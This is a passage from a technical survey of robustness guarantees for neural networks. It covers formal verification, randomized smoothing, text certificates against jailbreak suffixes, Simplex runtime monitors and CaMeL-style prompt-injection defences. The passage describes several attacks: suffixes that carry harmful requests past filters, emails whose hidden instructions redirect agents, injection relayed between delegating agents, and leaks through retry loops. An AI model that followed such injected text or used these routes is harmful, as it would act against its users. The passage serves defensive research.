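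The standard test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017) by adapting a linear-programming solver to handle ReLU units. One property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the way is clear.

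Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, three tools could answer all 186 questions within 116 seconds each, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

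These proofs are closer to what a safety engineer needs than most certificates researchers compute for images. Each proof shows that, across a range of flight situations, the network follows a rule that makes sense to a pilot, whereas an image certificate covers tiny changes to a single photograph. The 47 failures are also useful because each gives the developer a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule.

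### Bounding the output

Splitting every unit into cases is slow, so verifiers first try to bound the output without splitting. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with a range and computes, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output must lie in.

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ that both compute $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, and output $y = h_1 - 0.75\,h_2$. The input is 0.6, and a positive output means the right answer. If an attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.05, both hidden units lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The output is therefore at least $0.55 - 0.75 \times 0.65 = 0.0625$. Since this is positive, it proves that no change of that size can make the network give the wrong answer on this input.

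If the attacker can change $x$ by 0.1, the same calculation gives a range from −0.025 to 0.325, which proves nothing because it includes negative values. The two units are always equal, so $y = 0.25x$ and the output actually lies between 0.125 and 0.175. The interval method bounds each unit separately, so its range includes an impossible case in which $h_1$ is at its lowest while $h_2$ is at its highest. In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer, and the bounds can become too wide to be useful even when the network is robust.

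Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. In the example, they would see that both units equal $x$ and obtain the exact range. This becomes harder when a unit might be either on or off. Suppose $x$ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8 and the developer needs to prove that $y$ never falls below −0.05. Intervals only show that $y$ is at least −0.6. A verifier can instead enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Over this range, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is never above $0.8x + 0.16$ and never below $ax$, for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives

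$$y \;\ge\; ax - 0.75\,(0.8x + 0.16) \;=\; (a - 0.6)\,x - 0.12.$$

The best choice is $a = 0.6$, which removes $x$ and shows that $y$ is at least −0.12. This bound is much better than −0.6 but still not enough.

The verifier then splits the problem. When $x$ is negative, both units are off and $y$ is 0. When $x$ is positive, both are on and $y = 0.25x$, which is also at least 0. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete after one split. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound and stops if the bound settles the question. Otherwise, it splits one unit or one input range in two and repeats the process on each part. If the bounds are tight, this method needs far fewer cases than a full enumeration, but in the worst case it still needs exponentially many.

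The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors. It improves the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent, much as a developer trains a network, and accounts for the consequences of each split when computing the bounds. Zhou and colleagues add a step that discards parts of the input range the verifier has already ruled out. They say this more than halves the running time on some controller problems.

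### What verifiers can currently prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, and in 2025 it scored 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points in the main track. All the results in the table, which covers both tracks, are from α,β-CROWN.

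| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
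| VGG16 image classifier, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 verification questions about it, although the easiest allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformers better indicate how far verification is from handling modern AI systems, since language models are also transformers. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The simplified networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. Even with these simplifications, and with changes of just one brightness level per pixel, 75 of the 200 questions remained unsolved after 100 seconds each.

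The table doesn't measure how robust the networks are. The organisers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tests left out pictures that a simple method could verify, so a proof rate of 50% on the remainder means a higher rate overall. A question may also go unsolved more because of how the network is written than because of what it does. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that might be on or off. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the questions and the next best tool solved 35%.

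The reliability of a "proof" in the competition also depends on the program that reports it. Each of the 50 questions in a set called SoundnessBench has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is wrong. CORA claimed 18 proofs on it, and NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the test. Under the main scoring rules, the false proofs earned points. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with an allowance for rounding errors of up to one part in a million, the number of mistakes counted against CORA and NeuralSAT rose by 18 and 12, respectively.

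Other mistakes came from methods that were never meant to produce strict proofs. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 questions, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's claims were false. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains the errors. SobolBox, which mostly samples points and looks for failures, reported 795 of the sentence questions safe when only 433 were, so it was wrong about at least 362. It made these errors even though it spread its samples carefully across the space and searched further around the worst results. These questions had only 30 inputs, and sampling usually gets less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

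*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the small transformers. It lists some questions on which only one tool gave an answer, reporting a proof in about one second. That could be a real advance or another error, and a proof record that a separate program could check would show which. Kaulen and colleagues describe such records as a long-term goal for the competition.

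### Certifying by majority vote

Exact verifiers have to follow every unit in a network, which limits them to small or simple networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it uses only the network's outputs. In the version Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, and runs the network on them all. It then returns the class that the network assigns to the most copies.

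If the winning class has probability at least $p$ under the noise, where $p$ is more than one half, then no change shorter than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and the length of a change is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

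The formula follows from considering the worst possible network. Suppose the network answers "cat" on a region that contains 99% of the noisy copies. When an attacker moves the picture, the cloud of copies moves with it, and some leave the region. Among such regions, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. Moving the picture by 0.5 then leaves 91% of the copies inside, and moving it by 1 leaves 63%. Most copies stay inside until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary, at a distance of $2.33 \times 0.5 = 1.16$. Since no other region does worse, the certificate holds for a network of any size or design.

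Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the system estimates it from a finite number of votes. If all of 1,000 votes agree, the system can establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 agree, the radius is 1.91, so doing a hundred times as much work increases the radius by only about half. However, computers can run the votes in parallel, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*.

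This makes the certificate probabilistic, but much stronger than a bound on the failure rate for ordinary inputs. The defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the input, so the attacker cannot influence the draw. The small chance of error comes from an unlucky draw, and more votes can reduce that chance.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes when they are spread across a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by 0.003, or about 0.8 of one grey level. The certificate also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1, because that change has a length of 1. But moving every value by 8 grey levels, a common limit in research on image classifiers, is a change of length 12, about ten times the certified radius.

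More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$, and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$ they could certify a radius of 3, but for only 12% of the pictures.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and with a certificate of the required size. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised it considerably by using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labeled it. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma and colleagues used deterministic proofs instead. They trained networks partly against attacks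 and partly to keep interval bounds tight, so that a verifier could prove more about the finished network. The table gives approximate figures from these papers.

| Images and permitted change | Method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 per value | De Palma and colleagues | 80% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per value | De Palma and colleagues | 53% | 35% |
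| ImageNet, straight-line distance 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, straight-line distance 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 83% | 71% |

These figures date from 2019 to 2023, and later methods may improve on them. The two kinds of limit are not comparable, because a distance of 0.5 spread over a whole ImageNet picture is about a third of a grey level per value. Certification no longer reduces ordinary accuracy much at that distance, but it still reduces it a great deal at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues' proof covers 35% of pictures, and their network misclassifies almost half of all ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network had higher accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures, but its 45.8% under attack was measured in tests, not proved.

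A network's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy a verifier can prove and the accuracy measured under the best attack. Mu and Lim observe that the gap between these two figures is often wide, and that researchers rarely find models that improve both at once. They propose instead measuring the probability of failure under random changes, which takes much less computation but suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks.

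Certified accuracy, whether 71% or 95%, is an average over test images, so a car may still encounter stop signs for which its classifier has no certificate. The system can try to certify each input as it arrives, but it then needs a safe fallback for when certification fails.

### Certificates for text

Text has no straight-line distance, so researchers have to define the permitted changes differently, for example by limiting how much an attacker can add. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes erase-and-check, a procedure that protects a language model using a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. It defends against attacks that add meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past such filters.

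Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) to the end of a request. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions as harmful. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure also blocks it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The argument doesn't depend on the filter's internals, so it holds for filters of any size.

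Every extra version the filter checks is another chance to block a harmless prompt. For example, a question about how to kill a process on a server could look alarming without its last few words. The number of versions also rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To undo three insertions scattered through a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

Random deletion avoids checking every edited version of a text. Cullen and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues (2023) on certificates that count edits, in which a classifier takes a majority vote over copies of a text with parts removed at random. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability 90%, and the filter still recognises 99% of the shortened copies of a harmful request. If an attacker inserts six words, all six disappear from $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the copies. Those copies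 look like shortened copies of the original, so the filter flags at least 52% of all copies, which is still a majority. With seven insertions, the guaranteed share falls to 47% and the certificate fails. Few filters could recognise a one-sentence request from a tenth of its words, so the method is better suited to long inputs such as program files.

Neither certificate covers a paraphrase. When a user rewrites a request in new words or wraps it in a story, deleting words from the result does not recover the original request, and the number of edits between the two may be as large as the length of the request. If the filter recognises the paraphrase as harmful, a new certificate covers additions to that paraphrase, but the first certificate does not guarantee that the filter will recognise it. To certify against paraphrases, researchers would need a formal description of every text with the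 same meaning, and they have no such perturbation set for jailbreaks.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come from work by Casadio and colleagues, who started with sentences such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. They generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A language model then turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and for each sentence they drew the smallest box that contained all its variants. The verifier had to prove that a small network gave the right label everywhere in the box.

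α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions but proved only 433, although the designers had trained the network to resist attacks within the boxes. It is hard to know what the 647 counterexamples mean for a user, since a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs have the opposite problem, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. They also cover only the small network with 4,000 parameters that assigns the final label. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is much larger, and the verifier takes its output as given.

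These certificates cover the label a filter gives to a prompt. A proof about the language model's answers would also need a formal definition of harm, which researchers lack.

### From certificates to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers present them today, may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which need not depend on whether the original answer is right. They describe a classifier that gives the same class for every input, with a probability of 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.5$, randomized smoothing would certify its answer for every picture with a radius of 0.34, even though most of the answers would be wrong.

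Researchers can leave out wrong answers in tests because they know the correct label of each picture, but a deployed system has no such labels. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to change its class, the system may calculate a valid certificate for the wrong class. A certificate therefore cannot show that an input is free from tampering.

A certificate can, however, show that tampering within a known limit did not change the network's answer. Suppose the system receives a picture with a certified radius of 1, and the attacker can change a picture by no more than 0.5. The original then lies within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but they doubt that real attackers have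 one.

Attackers can also choose changes that the distance measure handles badly. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways by a few pixels leaves it just as easy to recognise, but changes thousands of values and usually takes the picture far outside the certified region. Researchers can certify classifiers against such changes directly. *TSS* (Li et al., 2021) adapted randomized smoothing to certify classifiers on some ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 94 of 100 cases. Those movements were much smaller, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

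Cullen and colleagues suggest that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows not to search inside it and can start further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This advice is sensible, although an attacker who gains only speed from a certificate would probably have succeeded without it.

Rounding creates a different problem. A proof usually treats a network's calculations as exact, but computers round each result, so the order of operations can change the outcome. In standard double-precision arithmetic, starting with $10^{16}$, adding 1 and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. Jin and colleagues, in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to find adversarial examples at distances that certificates had ruled out. A milder form of the problem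 appeared at VNN-COMP in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. Developers can fix the problem by having the verifier allow for the worst possible rounding at every step, as the tool PyRAT already does, but the proof then takes more work and the bounds become slightly wider.

Cullen and colleagues expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they reply that a false sense of security could cancel out the benefit. They support this claim about human behavior mainly by analogy with privacy technology, where they see a risk that formal guarantees will turn into advertising. The claim is plausible, but it is a reason to describe certificates accurately and does not make them less valid.

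If a proof about a trained network is correct and accounts for rounding, no later attack can succeed within the set of inputs it covers, even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power. No other evidence about a trained network has this property. The proof's practical value depends on whether that set includes the inputs that matter, so proofs are much more useful for some systems than for others.

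Proofs are most useful where a network has a few inputs with physical meaning. Engineers can then specify the whole range of situations the network might face, and no physically possible attack falls outside it. Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a machine within safe limits from every state in a specified range, where each state is described by only two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six. In a similar test of the stability of a drone's controller, the tool proved 68 of 80 properties and refuted the rest. To make this feasible, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

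## Guarantees from the design of the system around the model

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a machine is safe without proving anything about the network that controls it. They put a simple component between the network and the outside world and prove that this component stops every dangerous command. The network can still make mistakes, including ones an attacker caused, but the rest of the system limits the damage.

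### A verified backup for an unverified controller

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to vehicles, aircraft and robots. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, the machine normally runs under a high-performance primary controller that is not fully verified. When a monitor detects an imminent violation of a safety constraint, a switch passes control to a simpler, verified backup controller.

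Suppose a neural network is driving a car toward a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. The car's speed is $v$, it can accelerate by at most $a$, and its brakes always slow it by at least $b$. Let $T$ be the longest time from one check by the monitor until brakes ordered at the next check take hold. The monitor leaves the network in control only if

$$d \;>\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

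The first two terms are the distance the car covers in time $T$ if the network makes it accelerate as hard as it can. The third is the distance the car then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $T = 0.5$, the terms are 10, 0.25 and 44.1 metres, so the monitor brakes once the obstacle is within about 54 metres.

If the condition holds at one check, the car will still be able to stop in time at the next, whatever the network does in between. If the condition fails at the next check, the monitor brakes and the car stops short of the obstacle. The same argument applies at every check, so a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle. The argument does not depend on the network, so even an attacker who could make the network issue any command could not cause a collision.

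The argument does depend on $d$, $v$ and $b$. Suppose the monitor gets $d$ from a second neural network that interprets camera images, and an altered image hides the obstacle until it is 25 metres away. Every check until then passes. Even if the brakes take hold at that instant, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. The monitor and the brakes worked as the engineers proved they would, but the monitor's value for $d$ was false.

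*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture from control to perception. Adding more networks of the same kind gives limited protection, because they can share faults and one adversarial example often fools several of them. The better option is a backup that works differently, such as a radar with a simple rule for detecting solid objects. This could restore the guarantee against hitting obstacles, but it would not help the car obey a stop sign, because radar cannot detect what a sign says.

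The guarantee also restricts the network more than is usually necessary. If the car might meet ice, engineers may only be able to promise $b = 2.5$, and the monitor must then brake at 98 metres. On a dry road where the brakes achieve $b = 8$, 38 metres would be enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, the primary controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the backup can recover. The paper's system recalculates that region for current conditions and chooses among several backups. In tests, it kept a mobile robot safe while the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

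The backup controller need not be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that verification with checks made during operation. In one of their case studies, the neural networks controlling a group of F-16 aircraft sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. This proof still requires an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

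### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Prompt injection calls for a similar approach. A typical assistant receives the user's request and the text of an incoming email as one stream of tokens, and the model may follow instructions from either. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses ordinary software outside the model to keep the two apart. It builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

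Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, takes the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
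2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so Bob's address counts as untrusted because it came from an email.
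5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy written for the email tool. If the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses, the message goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user for approval.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before any model read the email. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. The hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this gap, which the labels and policies are meant to close. They should work even if the attacker fools the quarantined model every time.

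### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, plus a set of prompt injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later reruns have produced lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with a new defence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports running the banking tasks three times on each of two models, with CaMeL's policies on and then off.

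| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |

The runs differ in models and software, so they do not give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Some failures are also unrelated to security. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension of it, both systems failed 22 tasks because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. Both blocked another 17 tasks on security grounds, although there was no attack.

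The last two rows understate the policies' value against an attacker who can adapt, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. In those rows, the policies stopped five attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack requires a tool that the user's task never calls, so separating the two models is usually enough to defeat it. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the remaining third, where the policies matter.

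Some of the lost tasks can be recovered. Garby and colleagues built an agent that plans which untrusted values to accept. Before any model reads outside data, the plan can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A genuine bill and a forged one come from the same file, so a rule about where data came from has to accept both or reject both.

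That case shows why some loss of usefulness will probably remain, because many useful requests require an assistant to act on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this loss in a paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their designs constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks."

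### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL stopped all of these attacks in tests, but its developers did not prove that the interpreter tracks data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes does not. For example, the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition is false and the program does not change the variable, it stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the tracked part of the system, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

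Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a theorem that covers every program written in it. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an observer who sees only the public outputs will see each possible output with the same probability in both, apart from anything the observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers code that a language model writes during the run. Lean checked the proof, which applies to the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorem treats the language model as an arbitrary source of random text, so it holds however easily an attacker can fool the model. This is the strongest result so far for the view that a system can carry a guarantee its learned component cannot.

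A guarantee about one agent may not hold when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. An agent can treat text as untrusted and then include it in a message to a second agent, which takes the whole message as its user's instructions. They built a working attack on this weakness, then fixed it by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

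Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. Sending an email has a fixed meaning that a policy can refer to, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for every situation it predicted. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Hidden instructions could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading image could still cause the model that reads the screen to take the wrong branch, so that the agent clicked, for example, on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The car with the false distance fails in the same way, because its sound control logic acts on faulty perception.

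CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest and that someone has written a correct policy for every tool. Debenedetti and colleagues, in a passage Willison quotes, acknowledge that policies are a burden to maintain and that users, who provide the final check, may tire of frequent approval requests and agree to all of them.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Official statements since late 2025 have been pessimistic about fixing the model itself. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token, and nothing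 inside it enforces that separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way.

He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority. He advises limiting that authority with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. He cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on this approach. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

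OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, reaches a similar conclusion about the company's browser agent. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and says the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging. It trained a language model to search for attacks and then trained the agent to resist them. In one attack the model found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

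These statements are compatible with the results for CaMeL, because both organisations doubt that anyone can stop a model from being fooled, whereas CaMeL limits what a fooled model can do. The NCSC mainly emphasises restricting the agent's authority, while OpenAI's post mostly describes finding and fixing attacks faster. That approach preserves a general-purpose browser agent but provides no guarantee. OpenAI also advises users to restrict the agent's authority by keeping it logged out of websites when a task does not need an account.

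### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of engineering to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

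The argument has four premises. The world model includes every effect relevant to safety, or errs on the side of caution. The specification rules out every outcome that people would consider a serious harm. The verifier is sound and can handle the system's actual behaviour. Finally, the system acts only within what the verifier has approved. If all four hold, the probability of serious harm is no higher than the verifier's limit, however the AI system works internally. If the first two are uncertain, that uncertainty adds to the limit:

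$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{violation, by the model}) + P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{harm not specified}).$$

Suppose a verifier proves that the first probability is at most one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important and a 1% chance that the specification misses a serious harm, the total is still about 2%, and proving a tighter bound would hardly change it.

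The most common objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Under the proposal, however, the model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and it can deliberately overestimate what might go wrong. With the braking rule, for example, engineers do not have to predict the state of the road if they assume the worst braking it allows. But even for a car, a cautious model makes the verifier reject some safe actions, and this problem grows as the possible effects become harder to trace. A cautious model of how published advice might influence millions of readers could hardly rule out any harm, so the verifier would approve almost nothing.

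Harm is also difficult to specify. "Stop before the obstacle" can be written as an inequality, but there is no formal specification of harmful help, such as the help a jailbroken model gives. The definition allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, which helps when people disagree about a few well-defined alternatives, but not when a harm appears in none of them. This objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants and much weaker for machines with a narrow job.

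Critics also doubt that proofs can scale, since transformers of two or three layers are still hard to verify. Proponents expect AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving, with a small trusted program checking the results. They can also reply that the verifier need not analyse the network if it can check each proposed action instead. That is a good answer where checking an action is simple, as it is for the car, but checking an action whose effects spread through a complicated world could be as hard as verifying the network.

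Recent progress has come mainly in software, where the relevant world is small and well-defined. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, has the same three components on a small scale. It converts an agent's plan into a finite set of states and transitions, expresses the rules in temporal logic, and uses a standard verification program to check every path before the agent acts. One rule for a security team's assistant requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express the second rule because they examine one tool call at a time. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had designed the test to include rules outside CaMeL's scope.

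Even here the world model is incomplete. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in advance. The other six depend partly on facts available only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL has to check them as the agent works. For physical systems, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still considers complete verification of realistic learned systems out of reach and recommends monitors and verified Simplex-style safety limits in the meantime.

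### Harm in what the model writes

The most effective designs control actions and data flows. Ordinary software can check whether a car can stop in time, whether a payment goes to an approved account, or whether a private file reaches an outsider, all without understanding the meaning of the model's output. It can therefore enforce rules about these things even when an attacker completely controls the model.

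A policy that controls where data flows may not stop harmful content in an answer, because the answer is supposed to reach the user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a harmless example from a test of a data-flow defence called TACIT. A user asked an agent to book a hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the planted recommendation. TACIT's policy allowed this because public reviews may flow to the user, but the benchmark counted it as a successful attack. The same policy would allow a false summary or dangerous medical advice.

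These defences are even less suited to jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user whose instructions the system trusts. If someone persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model sends no data to the wrong person and misuses no tool. A developer can get a guarantee by restricting the model to replies that people have checked beforehand, which may suit a bank's help desk. But an assistant that writes freely needs a way to judge what its answers mean, usually another learned model, which an attacker can also try to fool.

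## Experiments on robustness and model scale

Developers have reduced many faults of machine-learning systems by using more computing power, and this might also reduce their vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The extra computing power can go toward a larger model, adversarial training, or longer computation each time the trained model answers a question. Researchers have tested all three, with quite different results.

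### Image classifiers

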